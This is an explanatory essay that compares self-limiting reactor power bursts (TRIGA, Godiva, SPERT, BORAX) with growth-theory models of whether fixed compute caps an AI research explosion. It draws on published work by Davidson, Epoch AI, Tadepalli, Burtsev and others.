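To find g, we also need the energy required to warm the core by one degree. *Maximum Reactivity Insertion*, a safety analysis for a different TRIGA, puts this at 71,200 joules plus 143 per degree Celsius of fuel temperature. The model implies that the fuel in the 2003 pulse warmed by an average of 2 × 0.00696/0.0001, or about 139 degrees. If it started at 20 °C, it was at about 90 °C halfway through the warming, where the formula gives 84,000 joules per degree. One megajoule then warms the core by 11.9 degrees, which removes 0.00119 of reactivity, so g = 0.00119 per megajoule.

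| Quantity | Formula | Model | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to grow by a factor of e, at the start | L/x | 6.2 ms | 6.4 ms |
| Peak power | x²/(2gL) | 473 MW | 523 MW |
| Total energy | 2x/g | 11.7 MJ | 12.6 MJ |
| Width of the pulse at half its peak power | 3.52 L/x | 21.7 ms | 21.7 ms |

The model's peak power is 10% too low and its energy 7% too low, which is about as close as one could hope for with a heat capacity taken from another reactor. A fairer test leaves out g. Peak power divided by total energy should equal x/(4L), or 40.5 per second, and the measured ratio is 523/12.55, or 41.7 per second. The exact agreement on width is partly luck, because the IAEA expects its typical values to be accurate only to within about 5%.

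In the model, power starting at 100 watts peaks about a tenth of a second after the reactor reaches its full prompt excess. The fuel barely warms until the last few hundredths of a second before that peak.

The pulse stopped itself after consuming less than a ten-millionth of the core's uranium-235, a far smaller share than in the bombs of 1945. A reactor consumes about 1.25 grams of uranium-235 for each megawatt-day of heat, so the pulse's 12.6 megajoules required roughly 0.18 milligrams, while a small TRIGA core contains at least 2 kilograms. A forecast that assumed the pulse would use all the fuel would have overestimated its energy by about seven orders of magnitude.

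### What doubling the prompt excess does

If x doubles, it takes twice as much heat to cancel it, so the burst's total energy doubles. The power also grows twice as fast, which halves the pulse's width. Releasing twice the energy in half the time quadruples the peak power. For the pulse above, x doubles when the insertion rises from 1.994 to 2.988 dollars. In the model, this raises the peak power from 473 to about 1,890 megawatts and the total energy from 11.7 to 23.4 megajoules, and shortens the pulse from 21.7 to 10.9 milliseconds.

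Only the reactivity above the 1-dollar threshold, x, drives the pulse. Raising the total from 1.10 to 1.20 dollars is a 9% increase but doubles x, so a small error in setting the rod has a large effect on a small pulse. Consistent with this, Svajger and colleagues found that the relative uncertainties shrink as the inserted reactivity grows.

Operators use the scaling as a rule of thumb. In the IAEA's example, the logbook records 2,100 megawatts for the last pulse at 2.25 dollars, and the operator wants to predict the power at 2.10 dollars. The prompt excess falls from 1.25 to 1.10 dollars, and multiplying 2,100 by (1.10/1.25)² gives about 1,630 megawatts. The operator doesn't need to know g or L, since neither should change much between two pulses of the same reactor.

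Predicting the first pulse of a new reactor is much harder than extrapolating from one pulse to the next. Svajger and colleagues compared the records of every pulse the Slovenian reactor had fired since 1991 with several models. They calculated that if every input were uncertain by 10%, the predicted peak for a three-dollar pulse would be uncertain by 59%.

### What the model leaves out

The model's equations give no burst for an insertion of exactly one dollar, because x is then zero. In reality, delayed neutrons still make the power rise. Leonard (1971) extended the model to cover delayed neutrons and heat loss, and compared the result with TRIGA pulses from 1.00 to 3.21 dollars.

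Delayed neutrons also explain what happens after the burst. When it ends, the prompt excess is −x, so the reactor's full reactivity is one dollar minus x. For the 2003 pulse that is 1 − 0.994 = 0.006 dollars, very close to the zero reactivity of a steady reaction. A smaller pulse leaves the reactor slightly supercritical, and the power settles at a low level once the fuel has warmed a little more. After a larger pulse the reactor is subcritical until the fuel cools, then reactivity recovers and the power comes back. Because the feedback ends the burst without shutting down the reactor, operators drop the rods a few seconds later. Leonard found that the power at the start of the delayed tail, the period after the burst when delayed neutrons sustain the power, is nearly the same whatever the size of the pulse.

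Vavtar and Snoj, in *Evaluation of Approximations in Reactor Pulse* (2021), checked the simple model's assumptions by building a fuller computer model that includes delayed neutrons, heat escaping from the fuel, the time the rod takes to leave the core, and fuel properties that change with temperature. Compared with the fuller model, the simple one predicts too high a peak, too narrow a pulse and too little energy. Part of the missing energy comes from the tail, where fissions continue after the simple model has reached zero. The simple model does not overestimate the peak of the worked pulse, but an inaccuracy in the borrowed heat capacity could easily mask an error of that size.

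Heat capacity rises as the fuel warms, so treating it as constant introduces another error. *Evaluation of the Fuchs-Nordheim model including heat capacity variation* (Barros, Cabral and colleagues, 2026) allowed for this rise, which increased the calculated peak by about 10%, from 297 to 327 megawatts. In the IAEA module, the difference went the other way. For a three-dollar pulse in one reactor, a constant heat capacity gave a peak and an energy about 20% higher than a varying one. These results are compatible because the constant value depends on the temperature at which it is taken. If the worked example had used the heat capacity at 20 °C instead of 90 °C, the model's peak would have been 417 megawatts and its energy 10.3 megajoules.

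Even with these corrections, the burst still overshoots the balance point and ends at an energy that the feedback determines to within some tens of percent.

### Metal assemblies that stop by expanding

Lady Godiva, a bare sphere of highly enriched uranium metal at Los Alamos, also produced bursts that ended themselves, but through a different feedback from the TRIGA's. It had no hydrogen to slow the neutrons, so each generation was far shorter than in a TRIGA. Its bursts ended mainly through thermal expansion, a mild and reversible version of the expansion that ended the nuclear explosions of 1945. Wimett and Orndoff, who worked on the experiments, write that Godiva produced the first self-limiting bursts of this kind in 1953.

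The Los Alamos report *Time Behavior of Godiva Through Prompt Critical* describes power bursts after sudden increases in reactivity, up to about a tenth of a dollar beyond the prompt threshold. The fission rate rose exponentially, went through a bell-shaped maximum as the metal expanded, and dropped to a low tail that delayed neutrons sustained until the automatic shutdown. The power reached 10,000 megawatts, about 20 times the peak of the TRIGA pulse above, but the burst lasted less than a millisecond, so it released less than 10 megajoules, which is less than the TRIGA pulse released. The overall behaviour agreed with a theory that, like the Nordheim-Fuchs model, treats the assembly as a single point.

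The assumption that each unit of energy has an immediate and constant effect fails for more intense bursts, because the metal has inertia and cannot expand as fast as the burst heats it. Suo-Anttila (2011), in *Dynamic Reactor Modeling with Applications to SPR and ZEDNA*, studied this in a later metal reactor at Sandia National Laboratories, whose pulses lasted about 76 microseconds. The feedback arrives late and the power keeps climbing in the meantime, so the pulse grows larger than it would if the metal expanded at once. The reactor then vibrates as waves of compression and expansion run through it. Suo-Anttila calculated the motion of the metal together with the neutrons, and the results matched measured pulses across the reactor's full range without any adjustment to fit the data.

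That success required a detailed model of one specific reactor. Engineers usually find the feedback coefficient by building the reactor, pulsing it and fitting the simple equations to the results. Wilson, Biegalski and Coats (2007) point out that the fitted value may change with the size of the insertion, which makes untested designs hard to predict. A delay in the feedback is a particular problem because it adds to the overshoot but is hard to detect in small bursts.

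Godiva, which produced about a thousand bursts in all, also showed that a burst can stop itself and still cause damage. *Fast burst reactors* (Hampshire, 2024) shows the reactor before and after an unusually large burst on 3 February 1954, which warped or broke several of its supports. Another accidentally intense burst later ended its use.

### Oxide fuel at SPERT

By the mid-1950s the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to put small reactors on university campuses and needed to know how much reactivity it could safely let students control. *Imagining the Worst* (2024), a chapter in Idaho National Laboratory's own history, describes the resulting programme, the Special Power Excursion Reactor Test (SPERT). Its first reactor started up in June 1955 at a remote site in Idaho. The experimenters expected to test some of the reactors to destruction.

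One series used rods of uranium oxide in water, much like the fuel of a commercial power reactor. Spano (1963) reports tests in which the initial time for power to grow by a factor of e ranged from 31 seconds down to 3.2 milliseconds. In the slow tests, heat had time to reach the water and drive some of it out of the core, which helped stop the power rise. When the initial growth time was under 7 milliseconds, the burst ended before much heat had left the rods, and extra neutron absorption in the hot uranium-238 caused essentially all of the shutdown. In the fastest test, power reached about 7,500 megawatts and the burst released about 110 megajoules, nearly nine times as much as the TRIGA pulse, without damaging anything.

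Spano also found an opposing effect. The rods bowed as they heated, which added reactivity and changed the shape of the burst. To isolate this effect, the experimenters ran one series with the rods held in place and another with them free to move. The uranium-238 effect was strong enough to end the burst in either case, but the bowing would have been easy to miss in a calculation that considered only the nuclear physics.

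A similar movement had helped cause an accident at another Idaho reactor, Experimental Breeder Reactor-I. Its reactivity rose with temperature under certain conditions, and in November 1955 the operators ran it without coolant flow to investigate. The fuel elements bowed slightly inward as they heated, which increased the power further. An assistant misunderstood an instruction and inserted a slow control rod instead of triggering the fast shutdown, and by the time the operator corrected the mistake, nearly half the core had melted. A reactor's feedback is the sum of several effects, some of which may amplify a rise in power instead of damping it.

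### When the fuel fails first

The Nordheim-Fuchs model gives the energy at which a burst ends, but not how much heat the fuel can stand. The average temperature rise is proportional to x, and some parts of the core always get hotter than the average. In the 2003 pulse, instruments recorded a peak fuel temperature of 259 °C, while the model implies an average of about 160 °C.

*Maximum Reactivity Insertion* uses this to calculate the largest safe insertion. It limits the fuel to 1,100 °C and assumes that the hottest spot warms 3.69 times as much as the average. In its worst case, the fuel starts at 200 °C and loses only 0.0000555 of reactivity per degree because it is heavily used. The hottest spot can then warm by 900 degrees, so the average can rise by 900/3.69, or 244 degrees. That corresponds to a prompt excess of 244 × 0.0000555/2 = 0.0068. With that reactor's delayed fraction of 0.0075,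 the largest safe insertion is 1.90 dollars.

This figure is conservative, according to the same analysis, and other TRIGA cores have withstood far more. The IAEA reports that standard TRIGA fuel has taken many four-dollar pulses safely, and that the prototype was licensed for pulses of up to five dollars. The limit varies so much because it depends on how strong the feedback is and how even the heating is, neither of which is a fixed property of chain reactions.

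The clearest evidence about larger insertions comes from reactors that experimenters deliberately drove past their normal limits. Samuel Untermyer of Argonne National Laboratory believed that boiling would shut down a water-cooled reactor by replacing water, which slows the neutrons, with steam. To test this, he and his colleagues built BORAX-I in a tank half-buried in the Idaho desert. In more than 200 experiments over 14 months, they pulled out control rods to make the power surge. The reactor threw scalding water up to 150 feet into the air, but each time the reaction stopped before the aluminium fuel plates melted.

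On 22 July 1954 they ejected the rod from a core set up for a larger burst. They had estimated from the earlier tests that the burst would release about 80 megajoules, but it released 135. Steam blew the reactor apart and sent a black column of smoke and debris more than a hundred feet up. Engineers later called this the threshold effect. Two hundred self-limiting bursts had correctly shown that boiling stops the reaction, but they gave little indication of how the reactor would behave once its fuel melted.

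The SPERT team approached the same boundary more carefully eight years later. The *SPERT I Destructive Test Program Safety Analysis Report* describes how they made the bursts faster step by step until the first minor damage appeared in the fuel plates. In November 1962 they inserted 3.5 dollars of reactivity. The *SPERT Project. Quarterly Technical Report, October-December 1962* records that power peaked at 2,300 megawatts and the burst released 31 megajoules, in line with predictions from the earlier tests. Feedback cut the power to about 5% of its peak. Then a sudden pressure rise of several thousand pounds per square inch tore the core apart.

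Parts of the fuel had reached 1,200 °C, far above the melting point of aluminium. The most likely explanation is that molten metal heated the thin layers of water between the plates so quickly that the water flashed to steam. The nuclear prediction was right, but it did not cover the event that destroyed the reactor about 15 milliseconds after the burst ended.

The oxide core in Spano's fastest test had the same initial growth time, 3.2 milliseconds, and released more than three times as much energy, yet it survived. Its fuel could hold the heat without melting and passed it to the water slowly. But in another SPERT test with oxide fuel, a reactivity insertion of about 2.70 dollars ruptured two fuel elements and bent about 140 others.

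## Growth theory: whether a fixed stock of chips caps the speed of AI research

Economists cannot test an AI feedback burst the way engineers test a reactor, so they rely on growth theory, which relates the pace of discovery to the number of researchers and their equipment. In these models, a fixed stock of chips may not slow the burst at all, may cap its speed, or may stop AI from improving beyond a certain level. The result depends on what the chips are used for and how far clever thinking can make up for a lack of testing.

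### Three jobs for the same chips

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, separate three uses of compute in AI development:

- Training compute produces new models.
- Inference compute runs finished models, including any that work as AI researchers.
- Experimental compute tests ideas, mostly by training trial models that the company never releases.

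These uses compete for the same hardware, so with a fixed stock, every chip that runs an AI researcher is one fewer for testing the researcher's ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and experiments took the rest. Running AI researchers now takes a larger share than it did. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, though outsiders have almost no data on how large that share is.

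### Why fixed hardware alone sets no ceiling

Research labour can grow on fixed hardware because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Leading AI developers now employ thousands of human researchers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that just one of these developers already has enough compute to run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs.

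Most growth models of AI research start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of the software, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for effort wasted when many researchers work at once. Trammell points out in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two teams writing the same paper achieve no more than one team would. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

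If AI does all the research and needs nothing but inference compute, R equals C × A, where C is the fixed amount of compute. The growth rate of software efficiency is then:

(dA/dt)/A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

When λ is larger than β, this rate rises as the software improves, even with a fixed number of chips. This is the same condition as r > 1, because the returns to research, r, equal λ/β. The amount of compute appears only in the multiplier at the front, so halving the chips would slow every stage of the burst but would not make an accelerating process fade. Similarly, the neutron lifetime in a TRIGA pulse affects the speed of the pulse but not its total energy.

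### Adding the need for experiments

This calculation assumes that researchers can improve software just by thinking. Ho and Whitfill (2025) object in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that even infinitely many brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to run experiments and wait for the results.

Economists often describe two inputs that depend on each other with a constant-elasticity production function. Let L be research labour and K experimental compute, and set both to 1 today. If they carry equal weight, the speed of progress is:

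speed = [½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. Tom Davidson works through an example in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) in which σ is about 0.83, or exactly 5/6. The inner exponents are then −0.2 and the outer one is −5. With compute fixed at 1, the formula becomes:

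speed = (½ + ½L^(−0.2))^(−5)

At L = 1, the speed is 1. At L = 100,000, L^(−0.2) is 0.1 and the speed is 0.55^(−5), or about 20. As L grows without limit, the labour term approaches zero and the speed approaches (½)^(−5) = 32, which Davidson rounds to 30. Under this formula, software cannot improve more than about 30 times as fast as it does now, however many AI researchers the company runs and however clever they are. Even reaching a speed of 16, half the limit, would take about 14,000 times as much research labour.

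The cap depends heavily on σ. The table shows the speed of progress as a multiple of today's speed, assuming fixed experimental compute and equal weights.

| Research labour, relative to today | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 3.7 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 4.5 | 10 | 32 | 270 |
| 1,000,000 times | 5.0 | 24 | 1,000 | 250,000 |
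| Unlimited | 5.0 | 32 | No cap | No cap |

At σ = 1 the formula reduces to the square root of K × L. Speed has no cap, but a hundredfold increase in labour raises it only tenfold. Above 1, labour can replace experiments altogether, and speed eventually grows in proportion to labour.

Early experience with AI researchers may not show whether a fixed stock of chips caps the speed of research. In the first row, ten times the labour gives a speed between 2.4 and 4.3 in all four columns, and it would be hard to measure research progress well enough to tell these apart. With a thousand times the labour, the columns differ enormously.

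Even without a cap, the need for experiments makes acceleration harder. At σ = 1 with equal weights on labour and compute, doubling AI labour multiplies research effort by only √2, so r has to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. Ho and Whitfill put compute's weight at about two-thirds, which leaves one-third for labour and raises the threshold to 3.

### A cap on speed leaves progress running

A company that reached the 32-fold cap would keep improving its software. Suppose λ = β = 1 and efficiency is now growing at a rate that would triple it in a year. With unlimited AI labour, efficiency would instead gain about 35 times its starting level every year, reaching 36 times that level after one year, 71 times after two and about 350 times after ten.

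Progress in this example slows in proportional terms, since the second year only doubles what the first achieved. It slows because ideas keep getting harder to find while research effort can no longer grow. But the equation has no upper limit on efficiency, so a ceiling would have to come from something outside the equation, such as a limit on how efficient software can be.

Automation could therefore bring a large jump in speed with no acceleration after it. If AI labour suddenly rose a thousandfold, research speed would rise tenfold at σ = 0.83. A further 1% increase in labour would then raise research effort by only 0.2%, and r would have to be above 5 for progress to accelerate further.

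### Epoch AI's bottleneck argument

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (early 2025) makes the case for a low cap. It argues that research needs both thought and data from experiments. Among the fields of software that Epoch AI has studied, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, both around three to four times a year. If the two inputs are complements (σ below 1), a burst on fixed hardware lasts only until it runs short of experiments, and continuing it then requires making more chips.

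Epoch AI had no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it looked at other industries. One study of US manufacturing put the σ between labour and capital at 0.7. According to Epoch AI, a σ of 0.7 would make a burst fizzle out before software efficiency had improved tenfold.

Davidson could not tell where this last figure came from, and reconstructed the argument as a cap on speed of about six times today's. The growth equation gives another way to reach the figure. At σ = 0.7, once software efficiency and AI labour have risen tenfold, a further 1% increase in labour raises research effort by only about 0.27%. Acceleration then continues only if r is above 1/0.27, or about 3.7. For any lower r, acceleration would stop within an order of magnitude, though progress would continue.

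Epoch AI also notes that programmers have automated much of their own work over the decades, with better libraries and more recently with AI tools, and that no research explosion followed. It considers all this evidence low-quality and accepts that σ could be 1 or more in AI research. It concludes that an explosion driven by software alone is unlikely by default.

### Davidson's replies

Davidson doubts that a σ estimated from factories applies to AI research. The economic estimates he had heard of run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which imply caps of about 2 to 100. They mostly come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an AI burst would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also show the effect of hiring more workers, not of workers becoming cleverer or thinking faster.

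Estimates of σ tend to be higher over longer periods, possibly because firms need time to find methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. This is speculative, since reorganising research may itself require trying things out.

A more direct reply is that researchers use compute to run experiments, and software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many experiments of a given capability on the same chips. In the formula, K then rises along with L. When both inputs double, so does the speed, whatever the value of σ, and the cap disappears. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* also treats the limit on how many experiments fixed chips can run in parallel as a major obstacle, but not necessarily a decisive one.

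Researchers could also do more with each chip-hour by testing ideas on smaller models, designing more informative experiments, and stopping unpromising ones early. Davidson expects such methods to matter far more in AI than in a washing-machine factory. He thinks it implausible that the maximum speed is below 10 times today's, and somewhat implausible that it is below 30 times, so he puts σ between 0.83 and 1. This range rests on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, so it gives little new evidence to a reader who finds a cap of 10 times today's speed believable.

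Finally, he argues that some ways to improve AI, such as writing better programs around an existing model, may need few large experiments. A shortage of compute would have to block all of these ways to prevent a burst. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that, despite such bottlenecks, effective training compute could rise by at least five orders of magnitude within a year on fixed hardware.

### If experiments must stay close to the frontier

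Some ideas may work in a small model but fail in a large one, so suppose a useful test must use at least 1% of the company's compute. The company can then run at most 100 tests at a time. A more efficient algorithm lets it train a better model on the same chips, but the next idea must then be tested in a model that good, which again takes 1% of the compute. The number of tests stays at 100, so K stays fixed and the cap returns if σ is below 1.

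This rules out small tests by definition, and it removes the reply that efficient software lets experiments use less compute. Researchers can still learn more by designing experiments of the same size better, but only until they have learned all they can from 100 tests. The warning about factory data still holds, and improvements that need no large training run are still possible. These two points make the manufacturing figures a poor reason to think the cap is low, but they don't show that it is high.

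Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that a burst driven by software alone isn't possible if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow, but they don't know whether experiments do. Researchers may learn little about the largest models from small-scale tests, though they can already extrapolate from some very small ones and might get better at it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got opposite answers about σ from the same companies' data, depending on whether they accounted for the scale of the leading models.

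Davidson thinks the frontier version of the argument implies that software progress should already have slowed. Over the past decade, the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen. If software progress depended on those experiments, it should have slowed too, but he sees no sign that it did.

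Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, answers that what counts as a "small" experiment has changed. An experiment on hundreds of advanced chips is small for a leading company now, but it would have been huge a few years ago. Such mid-sized tests may have revealed which ideas work at scale. Josephson's team found that the biggest past improvements, above all the transformer design behind today's language models, showed most of their benefit only with a lot of compute. Multi-query attention, a method that saves memory, is a more modest example. It made little difference to the small models on which researchers tested it in 2019 but became important as models grew.

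The team classified improvements mainly from published work and ran its own tests only on a small model. It also left out improvements made after initial training, which often use smaller models. Even so, its answer weakens Davidson's historical argument, because the mid-sized experiments of the past decade grew along with the supply of chips, and they could not have grown on fixed hardware.

### How scarce compute already is

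The 30-fold cap also depends on setting both compute (K) and labour (L) to 1 and giving them equal weight. This assumes that a little more compute would help today's companies as much as a little more labour. Critics point out that nobody has established this, and that the formula gives absurd results when applied carelessly. For example, a company with a warehouse of chips and one slow researcher could set K = L = 1 and conclude that adding a million brilliant researchers would speed it up only 24 times.

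Changing the weights has a large effect. If w is the weight on compute, the cap at σ = 0.83 is w^(−5):

- With a weight of one-quarter, the cap is about 1,000 times today's speed.
- With a weight of one-half, it is 32.
- With the two-thirds that Ho and Whitfill use, it is about 8.
- With a weight of three-quarters, it is about 4.

Ho and Whitfill get their figure from the share of research budgets that goes on compute, which they guess is between 59 and 75%. They reason that a company that spends sensibly will divide its budget so that another dollar does as much good spent on researchers as on compute. The large salaries for top researchers and the constant demand for chips suggest that adding more of either is far from useless. But budgets are only a rough guide to the figure, and the formula raises it to the fifth power, which magnifies any error.

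Past spending fits poorly with the simplest version of the bottleneck argument. If σ were well below 1 and compute simply meant chips, companies should have spent a shrinking share of their money on chips as chips became plentiful relative to researchers. Yet Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year after late 2022, compared with 2.3-fold for its staff. The frontier version of the argument seems more credible because it fits this pattern better. If companies need near-frontier experiments, they must keep buying chips just to run the same number of ever-larger tests.

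### Tadepalli's two conditions

The models so far assume that AI can do every research task and that enough weak researchers can match a few excellent ones. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) rejects the second assumption, arguing that no number of first-year students would do better AI research than the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

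Tadepalli's model divides research into many tasks. AI can do some share of them, and people have to do the rest. The number of human researchers and the compute for running AI researchers are both fixed. Here σ describes how easily one task can substitute for another. The model assumes σ is below 1, so a neglected task holds back research as a whole.

Software progress can help in two ways. It can raise efficiency, the work that each chip does on tasks AI has already mastered, or it can raise capability, the share of tasks that AI can do at all. If technology improves by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. An explosion requires both of these:

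- λη > β, so that efficiency rises fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas
- λμ > (1 − σ)β, so that the human-only share shrinks fast enough.

For example, if λ = β = 1 and σ = 0.5, each doubling of the technology level must both more than double efficiency and cut the human-only share by a factor of more than √2 (about 1.4).

A hypothetical company with 1,000 human researchers, whose AI can do 90% of the tasks and never learns the rest, shows why efficiency alone fails. As its software becomes more efficient, AI work on the 90% becomes almost unlimited, and all 1,000 people move to the remaining 10%. Research capacity can then rise no higher than 1,000/0.1^(1/(1−σ)). At σ = 0.5, that limit is equivalent to 100,000 researchers, a hundredfold gain. Growth slows because ideas keep getting harder to find. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the tasks that don't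 become more productive end up limiting overall growth.

Growth also slows if only AI's capability improves, but for a different reason. Suppose the company's chips can do the work of 10,000 researchers and their efficiency never improves. Even if AI learned every task, the company's total capacity, including its 1,000 people, could not exceed that of 11,000 researchers. Each new task AI learns spreads the same computing power more thinly. The company's research capacity is therefore capped while its problems keep getting harder.

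When both conditions hold, progress can accelerate as the human-only share keeps shrinking, even if it never reaches zero. The speed of automation therefore matters more in this model than when it is complete. Tadepalli's calibration suggests that, of the two conditions, efficiency is more likely to fall short.

The model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers. Tadepalli states that it leaves out the compute for experiments and training, so we can't use it to determine whether a shortage of either would prevent an explosion. If the supply of useful experiments were fixed, experiments would act like a task that AI never learns. With σ below 1, they would cap research capacity even if both of Tadepalli's conditions held.

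### When capability itself needs hardware

A shortage of experiments limits how fast AI improves, while too little compute for training or running the most advanced models could limit how capable it becomes. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the second limit with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute T multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithmic efficiency A. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 has no effect, because the better algorithms need more compute than the company has.

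They cite evidence that past improvements have favoured large training runs. But researchers may have found such improvements because compute was growing and companies wanted methods to exploit it. If hardware stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for improvements that don't require more of it.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates the feedback loop from the hardware. The model has a reproduction number, analogous to a reactor's multiplication factor, k. This number compares how strongly a gain in AI capability helps further research with how quickly further progress gets harder. When it is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. Extra research effort speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number, but cycle length still limits the speed. With a reproduction number of 2 and six-month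 cycles, gains can double no faster than every six months, however much effort goes in.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* reaches the related result that growth can't become infinite by a finite date if a cycle can't become shorter than some minimum. Training currently sets one such minimum, since a large run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues.

For the hardware scenarios, Burtsev marks two levels on a scale of capability, one for human-level AI and one far above it. In the reference case, software alone would take about 12 years to get from the first to the second. The compute needed to put a system into use rises 100-fold between them, after allowing for software savings, while the available compute grows by about 28% a year. All these numbers are illustrative assumptions. The scenarios differ in headroom, which is the available compute divided by the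 requirement when software reaches the first level:

- With headroom of 8, hardware stays ahead of the software and the burst is unaffected.
- With headroom of 2, hardware runs short between the two levels. On Burtsev's assumptions, the second arrives about four years late.
- With headroom of 0.75, hardware is already short at the first level, which arrives about a year late. The second is nearly eight years late.

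In each case the reproduction number at a given capability is unchanged. The software keeps improving, but the company has to wait for hardware to use it. This is a simplification, because AI that the company can't run also can't help with its research. Burtsev acknowledges that in practice compute may also strengthen the feedback or shorten the cycle.

None of these scenarios has fixed hardware. Even the comfortable one depends on new chips, because the second level needs 100 times as much compute as the first, and the company starts with only 8 times what the first level needs. If its compute never grew beyond that, AI in use would pass the first level but never reach the second, unless software reduced the requirement by more than Burtsev assumes.

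## Growth theory: how much progress a burst delivers before it meets a ceiling

A cap on the speed of AI research would not determine how far the research eventually gets. Total progress must also have a limit, because no program can do useful work without computing. The usual growth equation omits this limit. When economists add one, the size of a burst depends on how far away the limit is and how quickly improvements get harder to find along the way.

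### Why the usual equation reaches infinity

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, starts from the growth equation in the previous section:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Research effort, R, combines the labour of AI researchers, L, with the compute for experiments, K:

R = L^α × K^(1−α)

Labour, L, rises in proportion to software efficiency, A, while K stays constant because the chips are fixed. The new exponent, α, is the weight on labour, so labour and experiments count equally when α = 0.5. As before, δ sets the overall pace, λ allows for wasted parallel effort, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

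This version assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 1, so scarce experiments slow research without capping its speed.

Combining the two equations gives a growth rate, (dA/dt)/A, proportional to A^(λα−β). Each doubling of A therefore takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the one before, so doublings get shorter if λα is greater than β. Forethought defines the returns to research as r = λα/β, which means progress accelerates when r is above 1. This r already includes the slowdown from a fixed supply of experiments. The r in the previous section covered only labour, so it had to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate when labour and compute had equal weights.

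Forethought's middle values are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, which give r = 1.2. Each doubling then takes 96.6% as long as the one before. If the first takes 11 days, the first 20 doublings, which together improve the software a millionfold, take about five and a half months. Each later set of 20 takes half as long as the set before it. All the doublings together take 11 months, at which point A is infinite.

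If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, and if r is below 1, each takes longer than the last. In both cases, A has no upper limit but remains finite at every date.

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) state the general condition in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*. If capability, I, grows at a rate of at least a × I^m, with m above 1, it becomes infinite no later than I₀^(1−m)/(a(m−1)), where I₀ is its starting value. If the growth rate is at most a × I^m, with m no greater than 1 and a bounded, capability stays finite at all times. In the example above, m is 1.05 and a is about 1.85 per month, so the latest possible time is 1/(1.85 × 0.05), which is again about 11 months. Jafari and colleagues also show that limits on power, memory and bandwidth can rule out this kind of runaway. For example, if such limits kept the growth rate below a fixed value, capability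 could grow at most linearly.

An infinite value of A would mean software that does any amount of research with no computing, which is impossible. Forethought gives the example that a basic calculator will never match the thinking of a top human expert. The infinity is therefore a sign that the equation leaves out something that would slow the process earlier. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), similarly says that in physical systems, growth of this kind usually meets friction long before it would become infinite and bends into an S-shaped curve. The report adds that nobody knows where the bend would come for AI research.

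### A ceiling that wears down the returns

Cunningham and colleagues point out that the strength of AI feedback can change as the software improves, so acceleration at one moment doesn't guarantee acceleration later. Their rough calibration puts today's feedback below the threshold.

Forethought builds this into its model in a simple way. Suppose software can double N more times before it reaches its ceiling. At each doubling, r falls by 1/N of its starting value, so it reaches zero at the ceiling and progress stops. The model needs four inputs, and Forethought gives each a range:

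| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress from full automation | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research, r, at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| λα, the doublings in pace from one doubling of AI labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The estimate starts with an AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. That multiplies research labour by 900, but fixed compute and duplicated work make the gain in speed much smaller. A simple formula gives a speed-up of 15, and answers from the researchers Forethought cites imply 10 to 28. Forethought chose a middle value of 8 to be cautious, and it notes that weaker AI systems may have made the easiest improvements by then. The range for r comes from a measurement of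 progress in image-recognition software, with several large adjustments.

The straight-line fall in r is also an assumption, and Forethought says it could be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse while the software was still far from the ceiling, if further progress needed enormous experiments, or they might stay close to today's level until the software had almost reached it.

### Where the ceiling estimate comes from

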